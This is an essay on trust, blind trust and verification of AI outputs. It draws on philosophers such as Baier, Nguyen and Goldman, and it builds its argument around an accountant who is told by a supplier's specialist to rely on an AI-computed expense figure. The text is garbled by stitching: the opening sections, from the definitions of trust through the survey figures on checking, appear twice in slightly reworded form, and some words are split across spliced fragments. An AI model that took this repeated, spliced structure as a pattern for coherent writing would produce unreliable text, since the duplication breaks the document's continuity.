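# Trust, blind trust and how expert reassurance stops people checking automated outputs

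## What people mean by trust, reliance, faith and verification

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something, at some risk, in the expectation that it will do what is needed. People trust surgeons, banks and climbing ropes, and many now trust the answers that AI systems give them. Sometimes they have grounds that bear on whether the source is reliable for the task, such as a surgeon's record with the same operation. That is warranted trust. Blind trust is trust without such grounds, or trust that survives clear signs of error. (The "blind trust" of the law, in which a trustee manages a politician's investments and keeps the details from the politician, is a different thing.)

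Warranted and blind trust are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the person accepts the answer. A bad result doesn't show that the trust was blind, since good evidence sometimes leads people to an unreliable source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical work, therefore distinguishes whether the person had good evidence from whether the one they trusted was trustworthy.

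Suppose an accountant is preparing a client's annual accounts. An AI system has read the client's invoices and returned a single figure for deductible expenses. She could check every invoice herself, which would take an afternoon, or test a sample. A specialist from the system's supplier is in the office that week, so she asks him about the figure. He hasn't seen the invoices, but he tells her she can rely on it.

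His remark is a reassurance because it tells her she need not worry, whether or not he has evidence for it. It is probably also an endorsement, a statement that the system is sound in general, since he can hardly vouch for a sum he has not checked. He speaks with some authority because he knows the system and she does not. If she lets his judgement replace her own, she defers to him. It is hard to say whether she should, and the everyday word "trust" is little help in deciding.

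### What the grammar gives away

*Some Forms of Trust* (2011), a philosophical article, sorts sentences about trust by their grammar and shows that they differ a good deal in the evidence they require. Such sentences include "I trust that the train is on time," "I trust her with my keys," "I trust the rope" and "I trust him."

"I trust that the train is on time" uses "trust" in the thinnest sense. It means about the same as "I am sure the train is on time", and a person can say it without having looked at the departure board. The sentence about the keys names a task, and the article calls this topic-focused trust. Most people know roughly what would count as evidence here, such as whether she has looked after keys before or tends to lose things, and they know that her talent for the cello is irrelevant. How much evidence is enough remains vague. Nobody can say, for example, how many clean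 shirts justify trust in a dry cleaner.

Trust in the rope has no stated task, but the rope's function supplies one. The article's example is Harry, who trusts his old Honda. He doesn't worry about it starting on a cold morning, but he still might not drive it across the Rockies. It's not obvious whether one dead battery would count against the car. "I trust him" is even vaguer. It allows for exceptions (one can trust one's wife, though not to be on time), and it can persist against evidence in a way that trust in a rope should not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who keeps trusting a friend despite evidence of the friend's guilt.

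A listener can't tell from any of the four sentences whether the speaker has evidence. The verb describes an attitude, and the rest of the sentence indicates at most what evidence would be relevant. People can even knowingly trust against the evidence. For example, parents may lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible.

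Philosophers usually describe topic-focused trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In her influential article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier wrote it as "A trusts B with valued thing C". Most philosophers consider this form basic and think plain "A trusts B" is built up from it. Some disagree. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind, and Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton observe that hardly anyone would analyse love as "Antony loves Cleopatra for her ___".

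The three-place form is the useful one for the accountant, whichever form is basic, because she has to specify X, the task she trusts the system to do. She might trust it to add up a column, to read a crumpled, badly scanned invoice, or to identify which expenses this year's tax rules allow. Evidence that it does one of these well is poor evidence that it does another well. The specialist's remark about relying on the system also leaves out the task.

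### Relying without trusting

The specialist said "rely", which many philosophers would consider a more modest word than "trust". Reliance is acting on an output or on a person's word, whatever one's attitude to it. Baier's example is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. The neighbours may have nowhere else to buy groceries, so they keep relying on the shop after they stop trusting it.

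On Baier's account, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or the profit motive. The two therefore fail differently. Kant's neighbours told the time by his walks. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them. Those who trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises later writers for mostly keeping betrayal and dropping the idea of being let down. That idea is worth keeping. If the specialist knew of a fault and hid it, he betrayed the accountant, but if he said "you can rely on it" because he was in a hurry, he only let her down, which is surely more common.

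There are counterexamples to the goodwill account. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, and people trust strangers for directions without supposing that the strangers feel much for them. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are only relying on her. If she has agreed to bring lunch for both of you, you trust her to do it, and she owes you an apology if she forgets. Hawley's account seems to fit working life better, since people at work routinely make commitments to each other without any special warmth.

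Good grounds for relying on someone need not involve that person's character. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The audits give the client good reason to rely on the adviser, even though the client has no reason to trust him.

Checking on people also tends to spoil trust in them. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, but then secretly follows the car the whole way, has stopped trusting the friend. Small checks and sensible precautions, such as buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, don't have this effect, though nobody has said exactly where the line falls. In an audit, the accountant can add up a spreadsheet's columns without insulting anyone, but she may well feel that she is insulting the specialist if she checks the invoices while he is standing there.

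### A definition for machines

Engineers and psychologists who work on automation mostly use a definition of trust that leaves out goodwill, which is an awkward requirement when studying autopilots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. The definition still includes risk and a goal, so someone who does not need the system for anything has no occasion to trust it.

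Lee and See call trust an attitude, whereas other researchers had used the word for a belief, an intention or a behaviour. They placed all four in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. Circumstances often stop people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, and an accountant facing a deadline may use a figure she does not trust.

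Some evidence suggests that attitude and action do differ in this way. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then revised their judgements by similar amounts whichever kind advised them. So a survey of how much people trust AI is weak evidence of how much they act on its advice.

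### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers hold that the definition from automation research describes something other than trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) examines whether AI meets the requirements of the main accounts of trust. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system cannot betray anyone, and it has neither goodwill nor any sense of what it owes its users. Ryan therefore classes the prediction that it will perform as reliance. Ryan also worried that talk of trusting AI moves responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on "trustworthy AI", called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*).

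Pritchard goes further and argues that generative AI does not merit even the sort of trust a skydiver places in a parachute. He argues that a trustworthy informant must believe what they say, and that a system that does not understand its own output believes nothing, so its errors are more like a thermometer's faulty readings than lies. This argument depends on a claim about understanding that some researchers dispute, as he acknowledges. He also argues, without relying on that claim, that something is trustworthy only if the good outcome could not easily have failed to happen, which a high success rate does not guarantee. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 may still come close to jamming on every jump, and a skydiver who knew this would not trust it. This is a demanding standard that many human bookkeepers would sometimes fail.

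Those who defend trust in machines have several replies. Mark Coeckelbergh allows for "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to their users something like another person, though Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* favours Philip Nickel's proposal that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion over a question such as a diagnosis. It also describes Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's view that trust in a system whose workings nobody can inspect may rest on validation, robustness tests, its track record and expert knowledge. Faulkner counts confident prediction as a real kind of trust, but one that cannot end in betrayal. C. Thi Nguyen takes trust to be an unquestioning attitude, so on his view a person can trust a rope.

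Ordinary speakers side with those who defend talk of trusting AI. Everett and colleagues report an experiment in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people talk, but their usage could be confused. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the dispute as a question of conceptual design, that is, of what we need a concept of trust to do.

That seems the right way to take it, though the answer makes less difference to the accountant than one might expect. She needs the same evidence about the same figure whether we call her attitude to the system trust or reliance. The distinction matters more with the specialist, because he is a person and can let her down. She may have excellent reasons to think he is honest, and his honesty is good evidence that he believes what he told her, but it is not evidence about the invoices.

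### Faith

Faith is close to trust, and people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in Online Technology* distinguishes them by how they relate to risk. On its account, a person who trusts has recognised that things could go wrong and accepts that risk on incomplete evidence, while a person who has faith either has no evidence or does not consider it. The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a more exact definition, in which having faith in a claim means committing to act on it without looking for further evidence about it. Someone can therefore have plenty of evidence already and still act on faith from then on. An accountant who has watched the system get forty figures right and files the forty-first without checking it has faith in that figure in Buchak's sense, and may be quite reasonable to do so.

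Measures of trust sometimes include faith. Two of the questionnaires that Everett and colleagues collect have a subscale named "faith". In one of them, a faith item is about whether users who are unsure of a result believe the system rather than themselves. The same questionnaire has items on institutional credibility, including one about feeling assured because a reputable institution made the system and it must therefore have passed credible regulation. So a high trust score on such a questionnaire can come from people who have examined the system's performance closely or from people who have decided they don't need to.

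### Doubting, checking and acting

The accountant's response to the figure involves three things that the word "trust" conflates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes them. Scepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong and may need checking. Verification is checking it against something that does not depend on the system that produced it. Reliance, as before, is acting on it.

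Trust, reliance, faith and verification can each occur without the others. An accountant may doubt a system's figure but file it anyway because she is short of time. She may reject it on a hunch without finding anything wrong. Or she may add up the invoices herself and get the same total, but fail to notice that two of them are for the director's holiday. She has then verified the figure but missed the error, because she checked the arithmetic and not how the invoices were classified. Asking the system whether it is sure is not verification, and neither is asking a specialist who has not compared the figure with anything.

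Filing the figure is overreliance if it is wrong and she could have caught the error. An error that no accountant in her position could have found is bad luck.

Surveys suggest that scepticism about AI is common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. In a smaller interview-style study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify the output and 51% said they do so selectively.

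## What people mean by trust, reliance, faith and verification

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something, at some risk, in the expectation that it will do what is needed. People trust surgeons, banks and climbing ropes, and many now trust the answers that AI systems give them. Sometimes they have grounds that bear on whether the source is reliable for the task, such as a surgeon's record with the same operation. That is warranted trust. Blind trust is trust without such grounds, or trust that survives clear signs of error. (The "blind trust" of the law, in which a trustee manages a politician's investments and keeps the details from the politician, is a different thing.)

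Warranted and blind trust are hard to tell apart from the outside because both end with someone accepting an answer. A bad result doesn't show that the trust was blind, since good evidence sometimes leads people to an unreliable source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical work, therefore distinguishes whether the person had good evidence from whether the one they trusted was trustworthy.

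Suppose an accountant is preparing a client's annual accounts. An AI system has read the client's invoices and returned a single figure for deductible expenses. She could go through the invoices herself, which would take an afternoon, or test a sample of them. She asks a specialist from the system's supplier about the figure, and he tells her she can rely on it, although he hasn't seen the invoices.

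His remark is a reassurance, meaning that he is telling her not to worry, whether or not he has evidence. It is probably also an endorsement of the system as sound in general, since he can hardly vouch for a sum he has not checked. He speaks with some authority, because he knows the system and she does not. If she lets his judgement replace her own, she defers to him. It is hard to say whether she should, and calling it "trust" in the everyday sense does little to answer the question.

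### What the grammar gives away

*Some Forms of Trust* (2011), a philosophical article, uses grammar to sort sentences such as "I trust that the train is on time", "I trust her with my keys", "I trust the rope" and "I trust him". It shows that they differ a good deal in the evidence they require.

"I trust that the train is on time" uses the thinnest sense of trust. It means about the same as "I am sure the train is on time", and a person can say it without checking the departure board. The sentence about the keys names a task. The article calls this topic-focused trust, and here most people know roughly what would count as evidence. Whether she has looked after keys before and whether she loses things are relevant, but her talent for the cello clearly isn't. How much evidence is enough remains vague. Nobody can say, for example, how many clean shirts justify trust in a dry cleaner.

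With the rope, no task is stated, but we can infer one from the rope's function. The article's own example is Harry, who trusts his old Honda. He doesn't worry about it starting on a cold morning, but he still might not drive it across the Rockies. It isn't obvious whether one dead battery counts against the car. "I trust him" is even vaguer. It allows for exceptions (a man can trust his wife, though not to be on time), and it can persist despite evidence in a way that trust in a rope should not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who keeps trusting a friend despite evidence of the friend's guilt.

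A listener can't conclude from any of the four sentences that the speaker has evidence, because the verb only describes an attitude. At most, the rest of the sentence indicates what evidence would be relevant. People can even knowingly trust someone against the evidence. For example, parents may lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible.

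Philosophers usually describe topic-focused trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. Annette Baier's often-cited *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) puts it as "A trusts B with valued thing C". Most philosophers treat this three-place form as basic and plain "A trusts B" as built up from it. Paul Faulkner disagrees, pointing out that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton, who also disagree, compare trust with love, observing that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing.

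Whichever form of trust is basic, the three-place form is the useful one for the accountant because she has to specify X, the task she trusts the system to do. She might trust it to add up a column, to read a crumpled, badly scanned invoice, or to know which expenses this year's tax rules allow. Evidence that it can do one of these is poor evidence that it can do another. The specialist's remark that she can rely on the system also leaves out the task.

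### Relying without trusting

The specialist said "rely", which many philosophers would consider a weaker claim than "trust". Relying on an output or a person's word means acting on it, whatever one's attitude to it. In Baier's example, someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food at a local shop. The neighbours may have nowhere else to buy groceries, so they keep relying on the shop after they have stopped trusting it.

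On Baier's account, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, whereas mere reliance can rest on their habits, fear or profit motive. This explains why trust and reliance fail differently. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Those who trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later writers mostly kept betrayal and dropped being let down, which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises. Both ideas are worth keeping. If the specialist knew of a fault and hid it, he betrayed the accountant. If he said "you can rely on it" only because he was in a hurry, he let her down without betraying her, which is surely more common.

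The goodwill account of trust faces two objections. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, and people trust strangers for directions without supposing that the strangers feel much for them. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. If a woman always brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers, the colleague only relies on her. If she has agreed to bring lunch for both of them, the colleague trusts her to do it, and she owes an apology if she forgets. Hawley's account seems better for working life, where people regularly make commitments to each other without any special warmth.

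Good reasons for relying on someone need not involve that person's character. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has no reason to trust the adviser but has good reason to rely on him because of the audits.

Checking on people also tends to undermine trust in them, which can make an audit awkward. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, but then secretly follows the car the whole way, has stopped trusting the friend. Small checks and sensible precautions, such as buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, don't have this effect, but nobody has said exactly how much checking is compatible with trust. A spreadsheet can't be insulted when someone checks its sums, but the accountant who reaches for the invoices in front of the specialist may well feel that she is insulting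 him.

### A definition for machines

Definitions of trust that require goodwill are awkward to apply to autopilots, so researchers on automation often use one that doesn't. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. The definition still requires risk and a goal, so someone who does not need the system for anything has no occasion to trust it.

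Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers had used the word for a belief, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See arranged these in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system influence an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. Circumstances often prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, an accountant with a deadline may use a figure that she does not trust.

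Some evidence suggests that how much people say they trust AI can differ from how much they act on its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore weak evidence of how far people act on it.

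### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers hold that the definition from automation research describes something other than trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) compares AI with what the main accounts of trust require. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system cannot betray anyone, and it has neither goodwill nor any sense of what it owes its users. Without these, a person can only predict that the system will perform, which Ryan classes as reliance. Ryan also worried that talk of trusting AI moves responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on "trustworthy AI", called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*).

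Pritchard argues that generative AI does not merit even the sort of trust a skydiver places in a parachute. He says a trustworthy informant has to believe what they tell people, and a system that does not understand its own output believes nothing, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers dispute this claim about understanding, but his point about parachutes does not depend on it. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 may still come close to jamming on every jump, and a skydiver who knew this would not trust it. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it could not easily have failed, and a high success rate does not guarantee that. This is a demanding standard, which many human bookkeepers would sometimes fail.

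Those who defend trust in machines have several replies. Mark Coeckelbergh allows for "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to their users something like another person, though Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* favours Philip Nickel's proposal that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion over some question, such as a diagnosis. The same article describes Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's view that trust in a system whose workings nobody can inspect may rest on validation, robustness tests, its track record and expert knowledge. Faulkner counts a confident prediction as a real kind of trust, but one that cannot end in betrayal. C. Thi Nguyen takes trust to be an unquestioning attitude and accepts that people can trust objects such as a rope.

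Ordinary speakers side with the defenders. Everett and colleagues report a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people talk about trust, but they could be confused. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the dispute as a question of conceptual design, about what purpose a concept of trust ought to serve.

That seems the right interpretation, though it matters less to the accountant than one might expect. She needs the same evidence about the figure whether her attitude to the system is called trust or reliance. The distinction matters more when she turns to the specialist, because he is a person and can let her down. She may have excellent reasons to think he is honest, and his honesty is good evidence that he believes what he told her, but it is not evidence about the invoices.

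### Faith

Faith is close to trust, and people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in Online Technology* distinguishes them by their relation to risk. A person who trusts recognises that things could go wrong and accepts that risk on incomplete evidence. Faith, on this account, rests on little evidence or ignores evidence altogether. The philosopher Lara Buchak defines faith in a claim more exactly, as a commitment to act on it without looking for further evidence about it. Someone can therefore already have plenty of evidence and still act on faith from then on. An accountant who has watched the system get forty figures right, and who files the forty-first without checking it, has faith in that figure in Buchak's sense, and may be quite reasonable to do so.

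Some questionnaires that measure trust also measure faith. Two of those that Everett and colleagues collect have a subscale named "faith". One of these two questionnaires has an item on whether users believe the system rather than themselves when they are unsure about a result, and another item on whether they feel assured because a reputable institution made the system and it must therefore have passed credible regulation. A high "trust" score on such a scale can come from people who have examined a system's performance closely or from people who have decided they don't need to.

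### Doubting, checking and acting

The word "trust" covers three parts of how the accountant handles the figure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes them as scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong and may need checking. Verification is checking it against something that does not depend on the system that produced it. Reliance, as before, is acting on it.

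These do not always go together. The accountant may doubt the figure but file it anyway because she is short of time. She may reject it on a hunch, having found nothing wrong. Or she may go through the invoices and reach the same total, but fail to notice that two of them are for the director's holiday, because she checked the arithmetic and the error was in the classification. Asking the system whether it is sure is not verification, and neither is asking the specialist, who has not compared the figure with anything.

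Filing a wrong figure is overreliance if she could have caught the error, but bad luck if no accountant in her position could have found it.

Surveys suggest that scepticism about AI is common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, 38% of participants said they always verify the output and 51% said they verify it selectively.

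These percentages are self-reported, and "at least some of the time" includes a person who checks one answer in fifty. They also measure attempts at verification, not how often checking would have found a mistake. Only 3% of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* explicitly justified not checking. Most people who did not check seem to have lacked the subject knowledge they needed to do so. The accountant has that knowledge, but she has to decide whether the specialist's remark is a good enough reason not to use it.

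## When trust becomes blind

Suppose the accountant stops checking the figure and files it on the specialist's word. People usually stop checking what they trust, even when they have excellent reasons to trust it, so this alone does not make her trust blind.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one common form of trust is a disposition not to question something. Someone who trusts a rope in this way accepts without thinking that it will hold, and tends to dismiss doubts about it. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it but does not yet trust it in this sense, however good her evidence. An experienced climber gives it no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. For example, someone who questioned her calendar every time she opened it would get little else done.

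People's trust does not always match their evidence. After a driver swerved across a narrow road and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver than before, but could not stop worrying about other cars. Nguyen's toddler happily eats whatever Nguyen hands him, without having any reasons to. A climber may be just as unquestioning about her rope because it has held many times. Since she has grounds for her trust, blind trust must involve something besides not checking.

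### Four accountants

Four accountants use the same AI system. Each receives a figure for a client's deductible expenses and files it without opening an invoice.

- Ruth has compared the system's figures with the invoices for forty earlier clients, all of them small shops, and found no mistakes. The new client is another small shop, and the figure looks ordinary.
- Maya has never compared a figure with anything. She trusts the system because its reports are clear and well laid out.
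- Joan has made the same forty comparisons as Ruth. This client's figure is three times last year's, although the business has not grown. Joan notices this and files the figure anyway.
- Ines has made the forty comparisons too. Her client has just opened a branch abroad, and she lets the system decide which country's tax rules apply to each expense. It never had to do that for the shops.

Of the four, only Ruth's trust is warranted.

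### Whether the grounds bear on the task

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. Thomas Simpson's *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023) defends a similar rule, that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Simpson says "normally" because loyalty to an accused friend may sometimes be a reason to trust them against the evidence. This exception doesn't help Maya, because nobody owes loyalty to a program that reads invoices.

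Maya does have some grounds for her trust. She might say that a company careful enough to produce such clear reports is probably careful about its arithmetic. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in an AI system as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if the system became better or worse at its job while everything else stayed the same. If not, the trust is unwarranted.

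Their main example is very close to Maya's case. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If someone made the model much worse and kept the interface, a user who trusted the system for its looks would still trust it. They also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Maya's trust was blind too, although her figure may well be right, in which case no harm follows.

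Ruth passes the test, with a qualification. If the system had been worse, some of her forty comparisons would have turned up mistakes and she would have trusted it less. But if the supplier had replaced the model the night before she received the new figure, her trust would not have changed, because she has stopped checking. Nguyen has a similar worry about search engines, whose workings can change without their users knowing. Ruth's comparisons justify her trust only while she is using roughly the same system she compared, and she may be unable to tell whether she is.

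Ruth can also be wrong without trusting blindly. If the new figure contains an error that she would have found in the invoices, she has overrelied on it, but she still had good grounds for trusting it. Whether she should have spent the afternoon looking is a separate question, which depends partly on how much time and effort checking takes.

Ines has the same evidence as Ruth and could sincerely cite it. But Jacovi and colleagues also tie trust in AI to a particular task, which they call a "contract", and say that it depends on the context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, although its task looks the same in both cases. Ines's forty comparisons are evidence about shops' invoices and hardly any about foreign tax rules. When she extends her trust to the new task, her evidence no longer supports it, so for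 that task she is no better off than Maya.

Trust that spreads too far is, strictly speaking, a case of trust without relevant grounds, but it deserves separate attention because it is harder for the person who has it to notice. Maya might admit, if pressed, that she has never tested the system, whereas Ines would point to her forty comparisons. A rope's function limits what people trust it to do, but a general chatbot has no such obvious function, and it answers the tax question in the same box and tone as the arithmetic.

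A high success rate doesn't solve this problem, and a system with a low one can still deserve trust in some cases. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. But an explanation of how it works shows that it is usually right about certain kinds of case, so a user who knows which kinds can reasonably trust it on those. Ines therefore needs some way to tell the cases the system gets right from the ones it gets wrong, which an overall accuracy figure would not give her.

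### Whether the person still responds to signs of error

Joan's grounds were as good as Ruth's until she saw the figure. Her mistake was to keep trusting it afterwards.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with testimony, or learning from what other people say. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker argues against the view that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy unless there are special circumstances. As Michaelian (2010) summarises her position, a hearer who makes this assumption trusts the speaker blindly and believes gullibly. On this account, the hearer has to monitor the particular speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, but does not have to show that testimony in general is reliable, which would be hopeless.

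This seems to conflict with Nguyen's account, since a person who is monitoring a speaker has not stopped asking questions. *Caveat Usor*, an article on trust in AI, reconciles the two with the idea of epistemic vigilance, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues discussed in 2010. The article defines vigilance as a disposition to temporarily suspend one's unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. It does not require actively searching for those signs, which would be incompatible with trust. A driver can listen to music for hours without thinking about the engine and still pull over when it starts to knock.

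Ruth can be vigilant in this sense even though she checks nothing. But she has to read the figure before she files it, because she can't respond to a sign of error she never sees. Joan read the figure and knew enough to see what was wrong with it, so her trust was blind from that point on.

Joan could have opened this client's invoices without giving up on the system or changing the rest of her work. Nguyen gives the example of a friend with an encyclopedic knowledge of films who has probably made a mistake about the cast of *Late Spring*. One can question the friend about that film and still accept what he says about others. Nobody has specified how strong a sign of error has to be, but Nguyen says that it takes more to unsettle trust than a reason that counts only a little against the belief. A figure slightly above last year's would presumably not be enough, but a threefold increase in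 a business that hasn't grown surely would be.

Michaelian argues in *In defence of gullibility*, from research on how people detect deception, that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness works no better than trusting them blindly. If that is right, Fricker's careful hearer gains nothing from the effort. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to judge the specialist's honesty from his manner. It has less force against Joan's case, because she only had to take seriously a number that did not fit what she already knew about the client, which did not require catching anyone in a lie.

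With AI systems, nearly all the signs may be of this second sort. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) point out that language models write fluent, well-structured text with citations, so an unverified summary can look much like one a researcher has verified. A tired bookkeeper's handwriting might get worse along with her sums, but a chatbot's prose usually stays fluent even when its content is wrong. Its users therefore have to look for errors in the content, and they need to know something about the subject to recognise them.

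### Judging an expert one cannot check

Joan and Ruth are accountants and could do the system's job themselves, but their clients could not. A client who receives the finished accounts has to decide whether to trust the accountant, and perhaps the AI system too, without being able to assess the work.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

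- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

All five have some counterpart for AI systems, but they are not equally useful. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use with familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge.

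Arguments are the easiest of the five to obtain, since a chatbot will defend any answer on request. Laypeople often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that they can sometimes learn something indirectly, for instance if one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never manages a rebuttal. He is much more cautious about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing more. A chatbot replies this way on nearly every subject, so users can learn almost nothing from its manner. An explanation of an answer is more promising, but Jacovi and colleagues say the user must understand how the system really reached the answer and recognise that method as sound. A list of the invoices that went into a total would therefore help an accountant much more than her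 client.

Agreement is more treacherous than it looks. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. He shows this with a short calculation, which also applies to the specialist in the accountant's office. Let H be the claim that the figure is right, let S be the system's returning that figure, and let E be the specialist's telling her that she can rely on it. Having learned both S and E, the accountant should multiply her odds on H by

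P(S | H) / P(S | not H) × P(E | S and H) / P(E | S and not H)

where P(S | H) means the probability of S if H is true. The left-hand fraction measures how strongly the system's answer supports H, and the right-hand fraction measures what the specialist adds.

Suppose the left-hand fraction is 9. The specialist has not seen the invoices, so he is as likely to reassure her about a wrong figure as about a right one, say with a probability of 0.95. The right-hand fraction is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and her odds rise ninefold, as they would have if he had said nothing. If he had instead checked a sample of the invoices, and would endorse 95% of right figures but only 19% of wrong ones, the right-hand fraction would be 5 and her odds would rise by a factor of 45.

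He could still help her without opening an invoice by telling her how often the system makes mistakes, which would give her a better estimate of the left-hand fraction. He doesn't tell her that by saying "You can rely on it." The same reasoning applies to asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer. If the two models learned from much the same text, they may well make the same mistakes. Goldman doesn't require complete independence. The second source may even start from the first one's answer, as long as it examines that answer critically and would have had some chance of noticing an error.

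Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them have judged that the candidate has mastered the field. An AI system's nearest equivalents are test results and expert assessments. Jacovi and colleagues accept both as possible grounds for warranted trust, but only if the test is itself trustworthy, meaning that its cases resemble those the user will bring. A high score on accountancy exam questions is probably only weak evidence that a system can handle a client's messy receipts.

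Evidence about interests is often the easiest for a layperson to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that sells an AI system has an interest in sales, and so does the specialist it sends. The organisation that uses the system may have interests of its own. *Healthy distrust in AI systems (2025)* argues that distrust is justified when the social setting gives people good reason to believe that a system is being used in ways that conflict with their interests. A claimant might reasonably distrust an insurer's chatbot on these grounds even if it were technically excellent, because it may be good at doing something the claimant doesn't want.

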